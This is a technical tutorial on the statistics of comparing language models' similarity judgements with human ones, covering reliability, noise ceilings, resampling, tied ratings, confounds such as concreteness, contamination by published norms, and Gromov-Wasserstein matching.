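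The eight people had an ICC of 0.49. GPT-3.5's ranged from 0.58 to 0.71 across versions of the experiment, and the small open model Gemma-7b had 0.42. GPT-4, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o were much more consistent than the people. The models that came close to the human level of disagreement were therefore worse at predicting the human average than the models with far too little disagreement, which predicted it well. Ogg and Wolmetz (2024) had found the same with GPT-4 in *Measuring Alignment between Human and Artificial Intelligence with Representational Similarity Analysis*, despite setting the temperature to 1.0 to encourage diverse responses.

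Even a matching ICC would not have made Gemma-7b's runs a good imitation of eight people. People disagree partly because they hold different opinions and partly because they move a slider carelessly. Each person in this study rated each pair only once, so the data can't separate the two.

Whether the runs can count as subjects depends on the claim:

- For a claim about GPT-4o, there is only one subject, and the runs are repeated measurements of it, much like scanning one person 24 times.
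- For a claim about language models in general, each model is one subject. The 77 open-weight models that Studdiford and colleagues tested are a sample of this kind, although models that share a developer or training text are not independent.
- For a claim that a model can stand in for a population, each run is supposed to represent a person. The spread of the runs is then a result to check against people, and in this study it failed the check.

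A significance test that treats runs as subjects supports conclusions only about further runs of the same model with the same prompt. A laboratory could buy 1,000 runs of GPT-4o for about $750 and get a tiny p-value for almost any difference, without learning anything about other models or other people.

### Averaging runs

Averaging reduces random error by a predictable amount. Let r be the correlation between the matrices from two single runs. If the runs share a stable pattern and differ only by independent random errors, then r is also the share of a single run's variance that is stable. Averaging k runs leaves the stable part alone and divides the error variance by k, so the reliability of the average is

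r / ( r + (1 − r)/k ) = kr / ( 1 + (k − 1)r )

The Spearman–Brown formula estimates the reliability of an average over repeated runs. If single runs correlate at 0.40, the average of 8 runs has a reliability of 3.2/3.8 = 0.84. The gains then shrink, and it takes 29 runs to reach 0.95.

The formula helps to explain a result that might otherwise seem odd. Ogg and colleagues ran GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 at four temperatures. The setting changed how closely the runs agreed with each other but hardly affected the match between the averaged matrix and people:

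| Temperature | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.451 | 0.687 |
| 0.7 | 0.464 | 0.692 |
| 1.0 | 0.456 | 0.696 |
| 1.5 | 0.454 | 0.699 |

If a higher temperature lowered the correlation between single runs from 0.8 to 0.5, the reliability of a 24-run average would fall only from 0.99 to 0.96. That would reduce a correlation of 0.70 with human data to about 0.69. The same change would reduce the correlation much more in a study that used one run per model.

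### Variation that averaging leaves in place

All of this concerns the random choice of words while the prompt stays the same. A model may also have a stable reaction to one particular wording, and every run with that wording repeats it. Suppose that 60% of the variance in a single run's matrix comes from a pattern that holds for any reasonable wording, 20% from the wording, and 20% from random sampling:

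| Comparison | Expected correlation |
|---|---|
| Two single runs, same wording | 0.80 |
| Two averages of 24 runs, same wording | 0.99 |
| Two averages of 24 runs, different wordings | 0.74 |
| Two averages of 24 runs, each spread over four new wordings | 0.91 |

A researcher who only repeats one prompt would report a reliability of 0.99 and not notice that paraphrasing the prompt lowers the correlation to 0.74. Spreading the same 24 queries per pair over four wordings gives a matrix that depends much less on the phrasing.

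Ogg and colleagues repeated the word experiment with the same question but without the surnames and titles. The averaged matrices with and without names correlated at 0.965 for GPT-4, 0.968 for GPT-4o-mini, 0.941 for GPT-4o and 0.882 for GPT-3.5. Even with GPT-3.5's lowest ICC of 0.58, two averages of 24 runs with an identical prompt should correlate at about 0.97, so the names probably had a real effect on this model's ratings.

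Removing the names also raised GPT-3.5's correlation with people from 0.456 to 0.521, an increase five times the difference between its correlations at the best and worst temperatures. GPT-4o's correlation rose from 0.740 to 0.758, a bigger change than the gap of 0.004 between GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini in the original experiment. That gap is therefore too small to rank the two models.

### Correcting a correlation for noise

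Random errors add variance to both matrices, but if they are independent, they add nothing to the covariance between them. The observed correlation is therefore lower than the correlation between the two stable patterns. A standard correction divides by the square root of the product of the reliabilities:

corrected correlation = observed correlation / √( reliability of A × reliability of B )

An observed correlation of 0.60, with reliabilities of 0.90 and 0.70, becomes 0.60/0.79 = 0.76.

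The Spearman–Brown formula gives a reliability of about 0.89 for the matrix averaged over the eight human raters. If the reliability of GPT-4o's averaged matrix is close to 1, correcting its correlation of 0.740 with the human matrix for measurement error gives 0.740/√0.89 = 0.78. Most of the gap between 0.740 and a perfect correlation is then a real difference between GPT-4o and the group, at least with this prompt.

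Some studies use the same square root as a ceiling. *Temporal dynamics of visual representations in the infant brain* split the participants into random halves, correlated the two average matrices, and applied the square root of the Spearman–Brown formula to estimate the ceiling for the whole group, averaging the results over 100 splits. The equivalent ceiling for the eight raters would be √0.89, or 0.94, which is the figure to compare with 0.740.

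The correction misleads when its assumptions fail, for example when the errors are not independent. If people and a model both rated the pairs in the same alphabetical order, shared order effects would make the observed correlation too high, and the correction would inflate it further.

The reliability may also describe the wrong kind of error. Repeated runs of one prompt at temperature 0 give a reliability of 1, so the formula doesn't correct for variation due to the prompt's wording. The human reliability treats differences of opinion between people as noise, which is reasonable for a question about the group but not for one about individuals. Correcting a correlation for a subset of pairs also requires a reliability computed from that subset. Two runs may agree well overall because both rate animals as unlike tools, yet disagree about which animals are alike.

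Low reliabilities make the corrected correlation unstable. If the second reliability in the example were 0.35 instead of 0.70, the corrected correlation would be 1.07, which is impossible for a true correlation. A reliability estimate based on a handful of raters could easily be wrong by enough to distort the corrected value. The correction also does not make a result more statistically significant, because it divides the margin of error by the same number as the correlation.

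*Many but not all deep neural network audio models capture brain responses* reports uncorrected correlations and plots the lower bound of the noise ceiling next to them. This shows readers both the score and the room for improvement, and is usually safer than correcting the correlations.

### Why 2,211 pairs are not 2,211 observations

With 67 items, each item appears in 66 of the 2,211 pairs. If a model wrongly interprets "kiwi" as the bird, the similarity values for all 66 of its pairs change together. The cow–dog pair shares an animal with 130 other pairs. An ordinary p-value for a correlation overstates the evidence because it assumes that the pairs are independent observations.

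Treating the 2,211 pairwise distances among 67 items as independent can make p-values far too small. Suppose each distance reflects only how unusual the two items are, so that d(i, j) = uᵢ + uⱼ, with one number u per item. The correlation between two such matrices then equals the correlation between their two lists of 67 item values. A correlation of 0.2 has p ≈ 0.10 for 67 observations, but would have p < 10⁻²⁰ for 2,211 independent ones. Real matrices lie between this extreme case and full independence.

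Ogg and colleagues applied a Bonferroni correction for the 528 correlations among their systems in the word experiment. This accounts for the number of tests, but not for the dependence among the observations in each test. If the 2,211 observations were independent, a correlation of about 0.08 would pass the corrected threshold. Ogg and colleagues list a correlation of 0.103, between GPT-3.5 and a variant of BERT, as significant. The dependence could easily matter for a correlation that small, but it makes no practical difference to GPT-4o's 0.740.

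A permutation test handles the dependence by shuffling the item labels of one matrix, which moves whole rows and columns together. The p-value is the share of relabellings that match the other matrix at least as well as the real labels do. Systems A and B in the cat, dog, hammer and saw example had a Spearman correlation of 0.89. If we shuffle the six cells freely, 12 of the 720 possible orders give a correlation at least that high (p = 0.017). But four items have only 24 relabellings, and only the real one and the one that swaps the hammer and the saw reach 0.89. The correct p-value is therefore 2/24 = 0.083, five times as high.

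This test suits a study with a single matrix per system, such as one averaged matrix for people and one for a model. It can show whether a small or badly behaved model produces any human-like structure at all. A leading model should pass easily, because separating animals from tools is normally enough. The test can't show whether one model matches people better than another.

### Resampling items and people

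Researchers can compare two models using a bootstrap, which imitates repeating the study by drawing new samples from the existing data. For 67 nouns, this means drawing 67 at random with replacement, so some appear more than once and about 25 are missing. The researchers recompute both models' scores on the drawn nouns, take the difference, and repeat the whole procedure about a thousand times. The spread of the differences estimates how much the comparison depends on the choice of nouns. If "cow" appears twice, the matrix contains a cell that compares "cow" with itself. Schütt, Kipnis and colleagues (2023) exclude such cells in *Statistical inference on representational geometries*, and their simulations confirm that the estimate is then good.

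Resampling items makes sense if the items resemble a random sample of the things the conclusion is about. The 67 nouns name objects from a vision experiment, so resampling them cannot show how the models would compare on words like "justice" or "Tuesday".

Testing whether a result would hold for other people requires enough people. Nili and colleagues compared models across 12 simulated subjects with a signed-rank test, which checks whether one model fits better than another consistently from subject to subject. For real brain data with only four subjects, they permuted labels and resampled the images instead. The signed-rank test can't reach the 5% level with four subjects, because the one-sided p-value is 1/16, or 0.06, even if one model does better for all four. With eight raters, the minimum is 1/256. However, the test doesn't show whether the result would hold for other nouns.

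A claim about people and concepts in general needs both kinds of resampling at once. Schütt and colleagues found that the obvious way of doing this, drawing new people and new items in each round, counts the measurement noise three times:

naive variance ≈ V(people) + V(items) + 3V(noise)

Resampling only people gives V(people) + V(noise), and resampling only items gives V(items) + V(noise). The correction doubles the sum of these two variances and subtracts the variance from the naive bootstrap, which resamples both together. For example, if people, items and noise truly contribute 4, 9 and 2, the variance should be 15. The naive bootstrap gives 4 + 9 + 3 × 2 = 19, the two separate ones give 6 and 11, and the corrected variance is 2 × (6 + 11) − 19 = 15. Because the naive bootstrap overestimates the variance, it may miss real differences between models but will seldom produce false ones.

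When a study compares two models and involves no people, only the items need resampling. Extra runs still reduce the noise in each matrix.

### Tied ratings and zeros

All these tests need a measure of agreement, and the usual choices treat ties differently. Language models produce many ties, especially at zero. Kendall's τ, an alternative to Spearman's ρ, takes every two cells of a matrix and checks whether both systems put them in the same order. With C comparisons in the same order, D in opposite orders and N in total, the version called τ-a is

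τ-a = (C − D) / N

In τ-a, a tie counts towards N but adds nothing to the numerator. τ-b, the default in much statistical software, reduces the denominator when there are ties. In the four-item example, N is 15. System B has the same order as system A in 13 comparisons and the opposite order in 2, so both versions give 11/15 = 0.73. A matrix that contains only the division between animals and tools agrees with system A in 8 comparisons and ties in the other 7. Its τ-b is 8/√(15 × 8) = 0.73, the same as system B's to two decimal places, but its τ-a is only 0.53. Nili and colleagues recommend τ-a for comparing models that predict ties with models that make more detailed predictions.

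Spearman's ρ has the same weakness as τ-b, and the zeros in a model's answers could make it serious. Among the 67 nouns, 1,655 of the 2,211 pairs cross a category boundary. Suppose a model rates all of these at exactly 0 and orders the remaining 556 pairs just as people do, and suppose people rate every pair within a category as more similar than any pair across categories. The model's Spearman correlation with people would be 0.76, higher than GPT-4o's actual 0.740, even though it would not distinguish among three quarters of the pairs. The variant ρₐ, which doesn't reward ties, would give 0.58.

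Averaging over runs breaks ties between pairs without adding much information. If a model rates "cow" and "phone" at 0 in 23 runs and at 10 in one, the average is 0.42, and a rank correlation places this pair above every pair with an average of 0. One stray answer can move a pair past hundreds of others. Pearson's correlation is barely affected by a difference of 0.42, but it assumes a linear relation, which fails if people spread the cross-category pairs between 0 and 30 while the model puts them all near 0. For such a matrix, it is better to compute ρₐ separately within and between categories and to check the reliability of each part. If the order of the near-zero pairs changes from one set of runs to the next, comparing that order with people's ratings is uninformative.

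## Why two matrices can correlate without the same concept structure

A coarse division, such as animals versus tools, can produce a high RSA score even without tied ratings or random error. A short calculation gives the score that a single division produces.

### A correlation of 0.69 from one division

Suresh and colleagues studied 30 concepts, of which 15 were tools and 15 were reptiles. Each category contains 15 × 14/2 = 105 pairs, so 210 pairs fall within a category. The other 15 × 15 = 225 pairs combine a tool with a reptile.

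Now make up two dissimilarity matrices. In both, each within-category pair starts at 0 and each between-category pair starts at 3. Add a random number with a standard deviation of 1 to every cell, drawing separately for each matrix. The expected correlation follows in three steps:

1. The matrices have only the 3-point gap in common, so their covariance is the variance of the gap. A share p = 225/435 = 0.517 of the pairs has the extra 3 points, which gives 3² × p(1 − p) = 9 × 0.25 = 2.25.
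2. Each matrix has a variance of 2.25 from the gap plus 1 from the random numbers, or 3.25.
3. The correlation is 2.25/3.25 = 0.69.

Spearman's rank correlation across all pairs is about 0.70. It would be 0.50 with a gap of 2 points and 0.90 with a gap of 6. Yet the expected correlation is zero within the tool pairs, the reptile pairs and the mixed pairs, so one system might rate a saw as most similar to an axe while the other rates it as most similar to a spanner.

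The random numbers could reflect similarity judgements about the tools that each system repeats on every run, rather than measurement error. Both matrices would then be highly reliable, and averaging more runs would not lower the 0.69.

Correlating only the within-category pairs shows whether a match comes entirely from the gap between categories. GPT-4o scored 0.781 on such pairs in the study by Ogg and colleagues, so its match with people does not come only from that gap. But when pairs from several categories are pooled, differences in average similarity between the categories can still produce a correlation. Suppose both systems also rate the reptiles 2 points more alike than the tools, on average. Both then rate the same half of the 210 within-category pairs 2 points higher on average. This shared difference has a variance of 1, so the pooled correlation is 1/(1 + 1) = 0.50. The correlation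 returns to zero when it is calculated separately for tools and for reptiles. The reptiles may also divide into snakes and lizards, which can create the same problem, and each finer check uses fewer pairs. With 105 pairs, chance alone often produces correlations of 0.1 in either direction.

### The mimic effect

Two systems can also agree, for different reasons, on which items are alike. Suppose one system groups animals only by body shape, and another only by whether they are mammals. Given a shark, a tuna, a cow and a horse, both systems pair the shark with the tuna and the cow with the horse, so their matrices correlate perfectly. Now replace the tuna with a dolphin and the cow with a lizard. The first system pairs the dolphin with the shark, while the second pairs it with the horse. The correlation falls to −0.5, although neither system has changed.

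In *Obstacles to inferring mechanistic similarity using Representational Similarity Analysis*, Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues (2022) call the misleading match a *mimic effect* and the dependence on the choice of items a *modulation effect*. They first produced both effects with two formulas, one based on the straight-line distance between points and the other on the angle between them. The resulting matrices agreed closely on a made-up set of birds and bicycles but poorly on a set of dogs and aeroplanes.

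They then trained copies of VGG-16, an image-recognition network, on small photographs in ten categories. One network learned from ordinary photographs. The others learned from photographs with one added pixel whose position indicated the category. These networks came to rely on the pixel completely, classifying perfectly with it and near chance without it.

In one version, the experimenters placed the pixels close together for categories that the ordinary network treated as similar. On photographs with the pixel, the pixel-reading network's matrix then matched the ordinary network's about as well as two ordinary networks' matrices match each other. The match was much weaker when the pixel positions were unrelated to the ordinary network's matrix or reversed it. It was also weak for every pixel-reading network when the test photographs had no pixel.

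In a third experiment, Dujmović and colleagues used recordings from monkey inferior temporal cortex as the target. A network that had learned to rely on a small patch of the image matched the monkey data as well as one trained on natural images did.

One objection to these experiments is that the experimenters copied the target's matrix into the pixel positions, which is unlikely to happen in nature. Dujmović and colleagues partly answered this objection with a fourth experiment, in which they took the pictures from the monkey–human comparison and placed the pixels using only the category tree, with animate things near each other and faces near other faces. The resulting network matched human brain data as well as a network trained on natural images did, while random pixel positions gave a significantly lower score. Any feature that follows the category tree could therefore produce such a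 match, and colour, texture and shape may all follow it to some extent. Dujmović and colleagues acknowledge that the experiment doesn't establish that such a confound explains any published result.

All of their scores come from activations, but the argument applies equally to matrices built from answers, as the animal example shows. A person who pictures the objects and a model that relies on word co-occurrence can rank pairs similarly, because people tend to write about similar-looking things in similar ways.

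A defender of RSA can reply that a representation is its relations to other representations, a view philosophers call holism. Two systems with the same geometry would then, by definition, represent the items in the same way. Dujmović and colleagues answer that this abandons what psychologists usually want to know, such as whether the visual system identifies objects by their shape or by how they reflect light. They add that the modulation effect is still a problem for holists.

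The holist reply works better for concept structure than for mechanisms. If the claim is only that a model and people relate these 67 nouns in the same way, matching matrices support it, whatever features produced them. Extending the claim to other nouns is riskier, because they may include nouns such as "dolphin", for which different features could produce different similarities.

Another defence, from Kriegeskorte and Diedrichsen, is that the geometry usefully ignores which neurons carry the information, because a later stage of processing can read it out regardless. Dujmović and colleagues accept this for neurons but not for features of the stimulus. They object to inferences about mechanism, but consider RSA sound when researchers compare data with matrices that each express a definite hypothesis. In the later workshop paper *Inferring DNN-Brain Alignment Using Representational Similarity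 Analyses Can Be Problematic* (2024), Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues call for more studies that manipulate the images in theoretically motivated ways. For animals, this means computing the body-shape matrix and the mammal matrix before collecting any data, and choosing animals for which the two matrices differ.

### When activations and function come apart

A network can use two features equally well and still have a similarity matrix that mainly reflects one of them. In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) trained a small network on strings of 32 zeros and ones. It had to report the value of one digit, which is easy, and whether four other digits added up to an odd number, which is hard. It learned both tasks perfectly on new strings, but the easy feature accounted for far more of the variance in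 the activations just before the output. Training on the hard feature first narrowed the gap but did not close it.

RSA exaggerates such an imbalance. Suppose the easy feature accounts for 90% of the variance in the activations and the hard one for 10%. A difference in the easy feature then adds nine times as much to the squared distance between two items as a difference in the hard one, so the variance of its contribution is 81 times as large. The matrix of squared distances correlates at about 0.99 with a matrix built from the easy feature alone and at about 0.11 with one built from the hard feature alone. A second network that had never learned the hard feature would look almost identical under RSA.

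This finding concerns the network's activations. If an experimenter built the matrix from the two values the network reports, both features would count equally. A general question about how similar two things are leaves the weighting to the model, and Lampinen and colleagues' experiment doesn't show how a language model would weight the features.

*Same Cause; Different Effects in the Brain* (2022) shows a different limitation of RSA. Its simulation varied how similarly two artificial brain zones responded to certain properties of the stimuli, but the RSA scores stayed flat. This result, too, is about simulated activity, not answers.

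Networks that produce the same outputs can also have very different matrices. For example, suppose a layer of two units has activations (0, 0) for the cat, (0, 1) for the dog and (2, 0) for the hammer. The cat is at distance 1 from the dog and 2 from the hammer. If the second unit's activations are multiplied by ten and the next layer divides them by ten, every output stays the same, but the cat is now at distance 10 from the dog and still 2 from the hammer.

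Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, worked out the full extent of this freedom for two-layer linear networks, whose outputs are weighted sums of weighted sums of the inputs. If W₁ and W₂ are the two layers' weights, then for any invertible matrix Q,

W₂W₁ = (W₂Q⁻¹)(QW₁)

so replacing W₁ with QW₁ and W₂ with W₂Q⁻¹ changes the hidden activations without changing the output. For a task about a hierarchy of items, they found a solution in which the hidden activations form the shape of an elephant. The reverse also happens, and networks with the same representations can compute different things.

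Some constraints remove this freedom. If the network's weights are also as small as possible, the training data fix its similarity matrix completely. Robustness to random changes in the weights forces the network into such a solution, but robustness to noise in the inputs and good performance on new data do not. Braun and colleagues found the same principles in simulations of nonlinear networks.

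In *Stimulus symmetries can confound representational similarity analyses*, Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth (2026) found that a much more limited change is enough to alter the similarities. Four model neurons encode a direction on a circle, and each responds most strongly to its own preferred direction. If the preferred directions are north, east, south and west, the similarity between any two of those directions as stimuli, measured by the inner product of the activations, is 0. If all four preferences are turned by 45 degrees, the similarity rises to 0.5 for neighbouring directions and stays at 0 for opposite ones. A suitable readout can recover the direction perfectly in both cases. Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth prove that performance stays the same for any task that treats all directions equally, and they also observed the effect in networks trained on images.

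Both studies imply that a low correlation between two networks' activation matrices is weak evidence that the networks work differently. Neither result applies to matrices built from answers, because the networks in these studies give the same answers.

In *Contravariance Theory* (2026), Yamins and Nayebi also give a theoretical reason to expect agreement. They argue that the harder a task is, the fewer economical ways there are to do it. They consider pairs of minimal networks, in which almost every unit is needed for the task. They prove that if a linear map relates the two networks' activations in adjacent layers, the individual units match too. Another theorem extends a match at the last layer to all earlier layers.

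This does not fully solve the problem with activation matrices. Modern networks usually have many more weights than they need, so it is unclear how far theorems about minimal networks apply to them. Also, for one of the two common types of network the theorems cover, matching networks can still differ in the scale of each unit, which is the same change that moved the cat away from the dog.

### Word overlap, frequency and concreteness

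The simplest confound when comparing sentences is shared words. "The dog chased the cat" and "The cat chased the dog" are identical to a system that only counts words, and both differ from "Interest rates rose". On a varied set of sentences, such a system could match people's similarity judgments well, because most pairs differ in both words and topic. It would fail only on sentences that share words but differ in meaning, which a random sample seldom contains.

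A model might treat two nouns as alike because they are equally common, equally long or spelled similarly. Iaia, Choksi and colleagues (2025), in *The Representational Alignment between Humans and Language Models*, tested these possibilities along with concreteness, which separates words like "table" from words like "justice". Forty German speakers together judged all 9,880 possible triplets of 40 nouns, 247 each, by picking the odd one out, and then rated how concrete each noun was. Iaia and colleagues compared the matrix from the triplet choices with the word vectors that five models start from, before they process a word in context. The study therefore concerns the models' internal numbers, not their answers.

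A property can inflate a correlation only if it affects both matrices. In the two versions of BERT, nouns of similar frequency had somewhat similar vectors (0.17 and 0.19). But once Iaia and colleagues controlled for concreteness, people's choices were unrelated to frequency, length or spelling, so these properties can't explain much of the match.

Concreteness affected both matrices. A matrix containing only differences in rated concreteness correlated with the matrix of people's choices at 0.53, after controlling for the other three properties. The best model, word2vec, also reached 0.53, so a single concreteness rating per word predicted the human matrix as well as word2vec's long vectors did.

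Iaia and colleagues removed concreteness from the word vectors (feature ablation) to measure how much of the match depends on it. They fitted a regression on several hundred other words to predict a word's vector from its concreteness, then subtracted the predicted vector from the actual one for each of the 40 nouns. Correlations with people fell by 20.6% on average and by 26% for word2vec. Removing frequency, length or spelling never lowered them by more than 7.6%.

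Partial correlation does a similar job using only the matrices. For systems A and B and a confound C, it is

r(AB·C) = ( r(AB) − r(AC) r(BC) ) / √( (1 − r(AC)²)(1 − r(BC)²) )

In the example of tools and reptiles, each matrix correlates at √0.69 = 0.83 with a matrix of the category labels. The numerator of the partial correlation is therefore 0.69 − 0.83² = 0, so the whole correlation disappears. If concreteness correlates at 0.53 with the human matrix and at 0.28 with the word2vec matrix, controlling for it lowers the correlation between the human and word2vec matrices from 0.53 to about 0.47. This 12% drop is less than half of what ablation removed. Ablation subtracts everything in the vectors that varies with concreteness across a wider vocabulary, including other features correlated with it, so the contribution of a confound depends partly on the method used to remove it.

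The study's title describes the alignment as driven by concreteness, which is too strong if about four fifths of the alignment remains after concreteness is removed. The choice of nouns also favoured concreteness, because Iaia and colleagues drew them from the group of related words in which concreteness varied most and limited their differences in length. Removing imageability, which correlates with concreteness at 0.93 for these nouns, had a smaller effect, which is puzzling if concreteness itself drives the alignment.

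Whether concreteness counts as a confound depends on the claim being tested. A word's concreteness is part of its meaning, unlike its length, so a model that separates concrete words from abstract ones as people do shares some real concept structure with them. But this separation is no evidence that the model relates two abstract words, such as justice and love, as people do.

Partial correlation also works on matrices from ratings or triplets. Ablation needs a list of numbers for each item, so among the answer-based methods it suits feature listing, attribute ratings and association counts.

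### Published human norms in the training data

A language model's training data may also include the human data the model is meant to predict. Psychologists publish similarity ratings as tables, often online, and a developer who collects web text could include them. The model could then match people's ratings by reproducing the table, however its concepts are structured.

The human–model comparisons above contain no direct evidence of such recall. A model that repeated the eight raters' averages would correlate with them at close to 1, because it would copy their errors too, whereas a model that knew only what people in general think would reach at most about 0.94. GPT-4o's correlation was 0.740, well below what repetition would produce. GloVe can't repeat a table at all, yet it matched people better than GPT-4o did within categories. Iaia and colleagues collected answers from participants,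 and Bollepally and colleagues from students, for studies that appeared years after BERT and GPT-4 were released, and these models still showed some agreement with those answers.

Training on an example doesn't guarantee that a model will recall it either. The example of North Korea and China is famous among psychologists, but the models that Uprety and colleagues tested did not reliably reproduce its asymmetry.

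The model may still partly recall older, widely copied norms. To test for this, a researcher could collect new ratings of the published items from people similar to the original raters. A model that recalls the published table should match its average better than an equally reliable new average, because only the published average contains the original raters' errors. The researcher could also add items that no published table covers and check whether the agreement falls.

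### Nearby pairs and altered sentences

A correlation over all pairs mostly reflects large differences, such as those between a sentence about football and one about taxes. Wu and Khosla (2026), in *Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models*, developed a version of RSA that gives nearby pairs more weight. They rank the distances in each matrix once, over all pairs, and compute a weighted correlation of the ranks u and v:

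NW-RSA = Σ W(u − ū)(v − v̄) / √( Σ W(u − ū)² · Σ W(v − v̄)² )

Here ū and v̄ are weighted averages, and W is the weight of a pair. In the simplest scheme, W is 1 if one item is among the other's k nearest neighbours in either model, and 0 otherwise. If every pair has a weight of 1, this is ordinary RSA. In a toy case with 20 points in five classes, after the points were shuffled within each class, ordinary RSA gave 0.93 and the nearest-neighbour weighting gave −0.16.

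Wu and Khosla compared the hidden states of 16 language models, from BERT-like encoders to recent Llama, Qwen and Mistral models. On ordinary web text, the average correlation between two models was about 0.53 over all pairs of sentences. It fell to 0.31 when each sentence was compared only with the nearest 20% of the other sentences, and to about 0.10 with the nearest 0.5%.

The last figure understates the agreement. If two matrices were unrelated, about half of the selected pairs would be close in the first matrix and at any distance in the second, and the other half would be the reverse. The ranks of these pairs would correlate at about −0.6, so a score of 0.10 is well above chance. Wu and Khosla also tried weights that fall off gradually with distance in both models, which avoid this bias, and report the same pattern. But distances among near neighbours also vary less, and a narrow range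 lowers any correlation, even if the models disagree no more there than elsewhere.

A second comparison gives a more favourable picture. Wu and Khosla built groups of 50 related sentences and correlated the models' matrices within each group:

| What the sentences in a group share | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| The same task or correct response | 0.52 |
| The same meaning in different words | 0.50 |
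| The same discourse context | 0.46 |
| The same relations between different entities | 0.44 |
| The same grammatical form with different content | 0.33 |

The correlation was 0.48 across sentences from different groups. The correlation between the models is therefore about as strong for differences among paraphrases as for differences between unrelated sentences. Some of the correlation among paraphrases may still come from length or word choice, which vary within a group.

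Wu and Khosla also introduced *counterfactual RSA* to find out what the agreement depends on. They alter every sentence in one respect, for example by changing "Not all the guests left" to "All the guests did not leave, not one". The first model's matrix still contains the distances between the original sentences, but each cell of the second model's matrix contains the distance from one original sentence to the altered version of another. If the correlation between the two matrices falls, the agreement depended on something that the alteration changed.

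Changes to logical scope (what words like "not" and "all" apply to) reduced the agreement substantially more than the tested changes to syntax, who did what to whom, or discourse structure. Replacing sentences with lists of words or with nonsense words in grammatical order also reduced it. The size of each drop may depend partly on how much the alteration changes the sentence, so it isn't a pure measure of which aspect of meaning matters most.

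Wu and Khosla used hidden states, but both methods need only distances. A researcher could ask a model to rate original sentences against altered ones. This would take n(n − 1) questions for n sentences.

### Matching the items without their labels

In ordinary RSA, the researcher specifies which row of one matrix corresponds to which row of the other. A stricter test withholds the labels and checks whether the distances alone can recover them. Suppose the distances in one matrix are 1 for cat–dog, 4 for dog–hammer and 5 for cat–hammer. The other matrix has unlabelled items X, Y and Z, with distances of 4.2 for X–Y, 1.1 for X–Z and 5.1 for Y–Z. The best match pairs X with dog, Y with hammer and Z with cat.

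Gromov-Wasserstein alignment does this for larger matrices. It looks for a table Γ in which Γ(i, k) is the weight given to matching item i in the first matrix with item k in the second. Every item has the same total weight, and the algorithm tries to minimise

Σ ( D(i, j) − D′(k, l) )² Γ(i, k) Γ(j, l)

over all combinations of i, j, k and l. The sum is small when pairs of matched items have similar distances in both matrices. The researcher uses the labels only at the end, to count the correct matches.

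In the example of 15 tools and 15 reptiles, this test would almost certainly fail. The distances within each category are unrelated between the two matrices, and because the categories are the same size, the algorithm could as easily match tools to reptiles as tools to tools. Despite the correlation of 0.69, it would match about one item in 30 correctly on average, no better than guessing.

Kawakita, Oizumi and colleagues (2023), in *Gromov-Wasserstein unsupervised alignment reveals structural correspondences*, applied the method to models' answers. They used ratings of 93 colours from 426 people with typical colour vision and 257 with red-green colour blindness, and had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 rate the same colours from their hexadecimal codes. For comparison, they calculated distances from the colours' RGB values and from LAB, a colour space meant to reflect perceived differences. The algorithm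 can get stuck on a poor solution, so they ran it 500 times for each comparison and kept the best result by its own criterion, without looking at the labels:

| Compared with people with typical colour vision | Spearman correlation | Colours matched correctly |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.77 | 91.4% |
| LAB | 0.71 | 4.3% |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.62 | 11.8% |
| RGB | 0.60 | 5.4% |
| Guessing | 0 | 1.1% |

The correlations of GPT-4 and LAB differ by only 0.06, but GPT-4's matrix was enough to identify 85 of the 93 colours, and LAB's only 4. GPT-4's identification result is much better evidence of detailed agreement than its correlation of 0.77. The result also makes it unlikely that GPT-4 simply subtracted one colour code from another, a possible explanation for the colour results of Marjieh and colleagues. GPT-4 Vision, which was given patches of colour, did slightly worse than GPT-4 did with codes.

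A low matching rate is harder to interpret. GPT-3.5 often confused a colour with a similar one, which counts as an error even though it reflects shared structure. Colours also form a rough circle, and rotating or flipping that circle changes the distances between colours very little, so the algorithm may settle on a match that is consistently wrong. The matrix from people with colour blindness correlated at 0.57 with the one from people with typical vision, but only 7.5% of the colours matched. The two groups surely share more of their colour concepts than that.

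The method can also distinguish models that correlate with people for different reasons. *Investigating fine- and coarse-grained structural correspondences* (Takahashi, Sasaki and colleagues, 2025) applied it to the internal representations of vision models, using the 1,854 objects of the THINGS database. Models trained with CLIP, a method that pairs images with text, matched people well on both individual objects and broad categories. Self-supervised models, which learn from images without labels, matched few individual objects but still grouped objects into clusters that resembled the broad human categories.

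## Comparing one model's matrices across tasks, prompts and training

Even when a model's matrix matches the human one for good reasons, it may reflect the prompt more than the model. To check, researchers build several matrices from one model under different conditions and compare them with each other.

Suresh and colleagues compared the concept structures produced by three elicitation tasks, using the same 15 tools and 15 reptiles in each. They call the agreement among these structures *structure coherence*, and they measured it in people first to get a baseline for the models.

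### Three tasks in people

The three human data sets come from different people, countries and decades. For the first, 1,003 participants in Belgium listed features of 295 things in Dutch, and four raters then judged which features each thing has. Suresh and colleagues took their 30 concepts from this older study and counted a feature as present if at least one rater judged that the thing had it. For the second, 18 American online workers made triplet choices in 2022. For the third, ten American online workers rated all 435 pairs from 1 to 7 in 2023.

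Suresh and colleagues turned the answers from each task into a map of the 30 concepts and compared the maps using the squared Procrustes correlation. This is the same R² used to compare 77 open-weight models with human choices about THINGS objects. It measures the share of one map's spread that the other accounts for when the two are best aligned. It can also be calculated directly by first centring both maps, scaling each so that the items' squared distances from the centre add up to 1, and rotating one to fit the other. Multiplying each item's matching coordinates in the two maps and adding up all the products then gives the Procrustes correlation, r = Σ xᵢ · yᵢ, and r² equals R².

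Here are two made-up maps that are already in their best alignment:

| Item | Map 1 | Map 2 |
|---|---|---|
| cat | (−3, 1) | (−3, 1) |
| dog | (−3, −1) | (−3, −1) |
| hammer | (3, 1) | (3, −1) |
| saw | (3, −1) | (3, 1) |

The squared distances from the centre add up to 40 in each map. The products of the first coordinates add up to 36 and those of the second coordinates add up to 0, so r = 36/40 = 0.9 and r² = 0.81. All of the 0.81 comes from the division between animals and tools. The cat is nearer to the hammer in one map and to the saw in the other, and the tool nearer to the dog also changes.

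The human maps agreed closely, with squared correlations of 0.96 between features and triplets, 0.84 between features and ratings, and 0.72 between triplets and ratings. Suresh and colleagues conclude that human concepts of concrete objects are robust to changes in task, language and culture.

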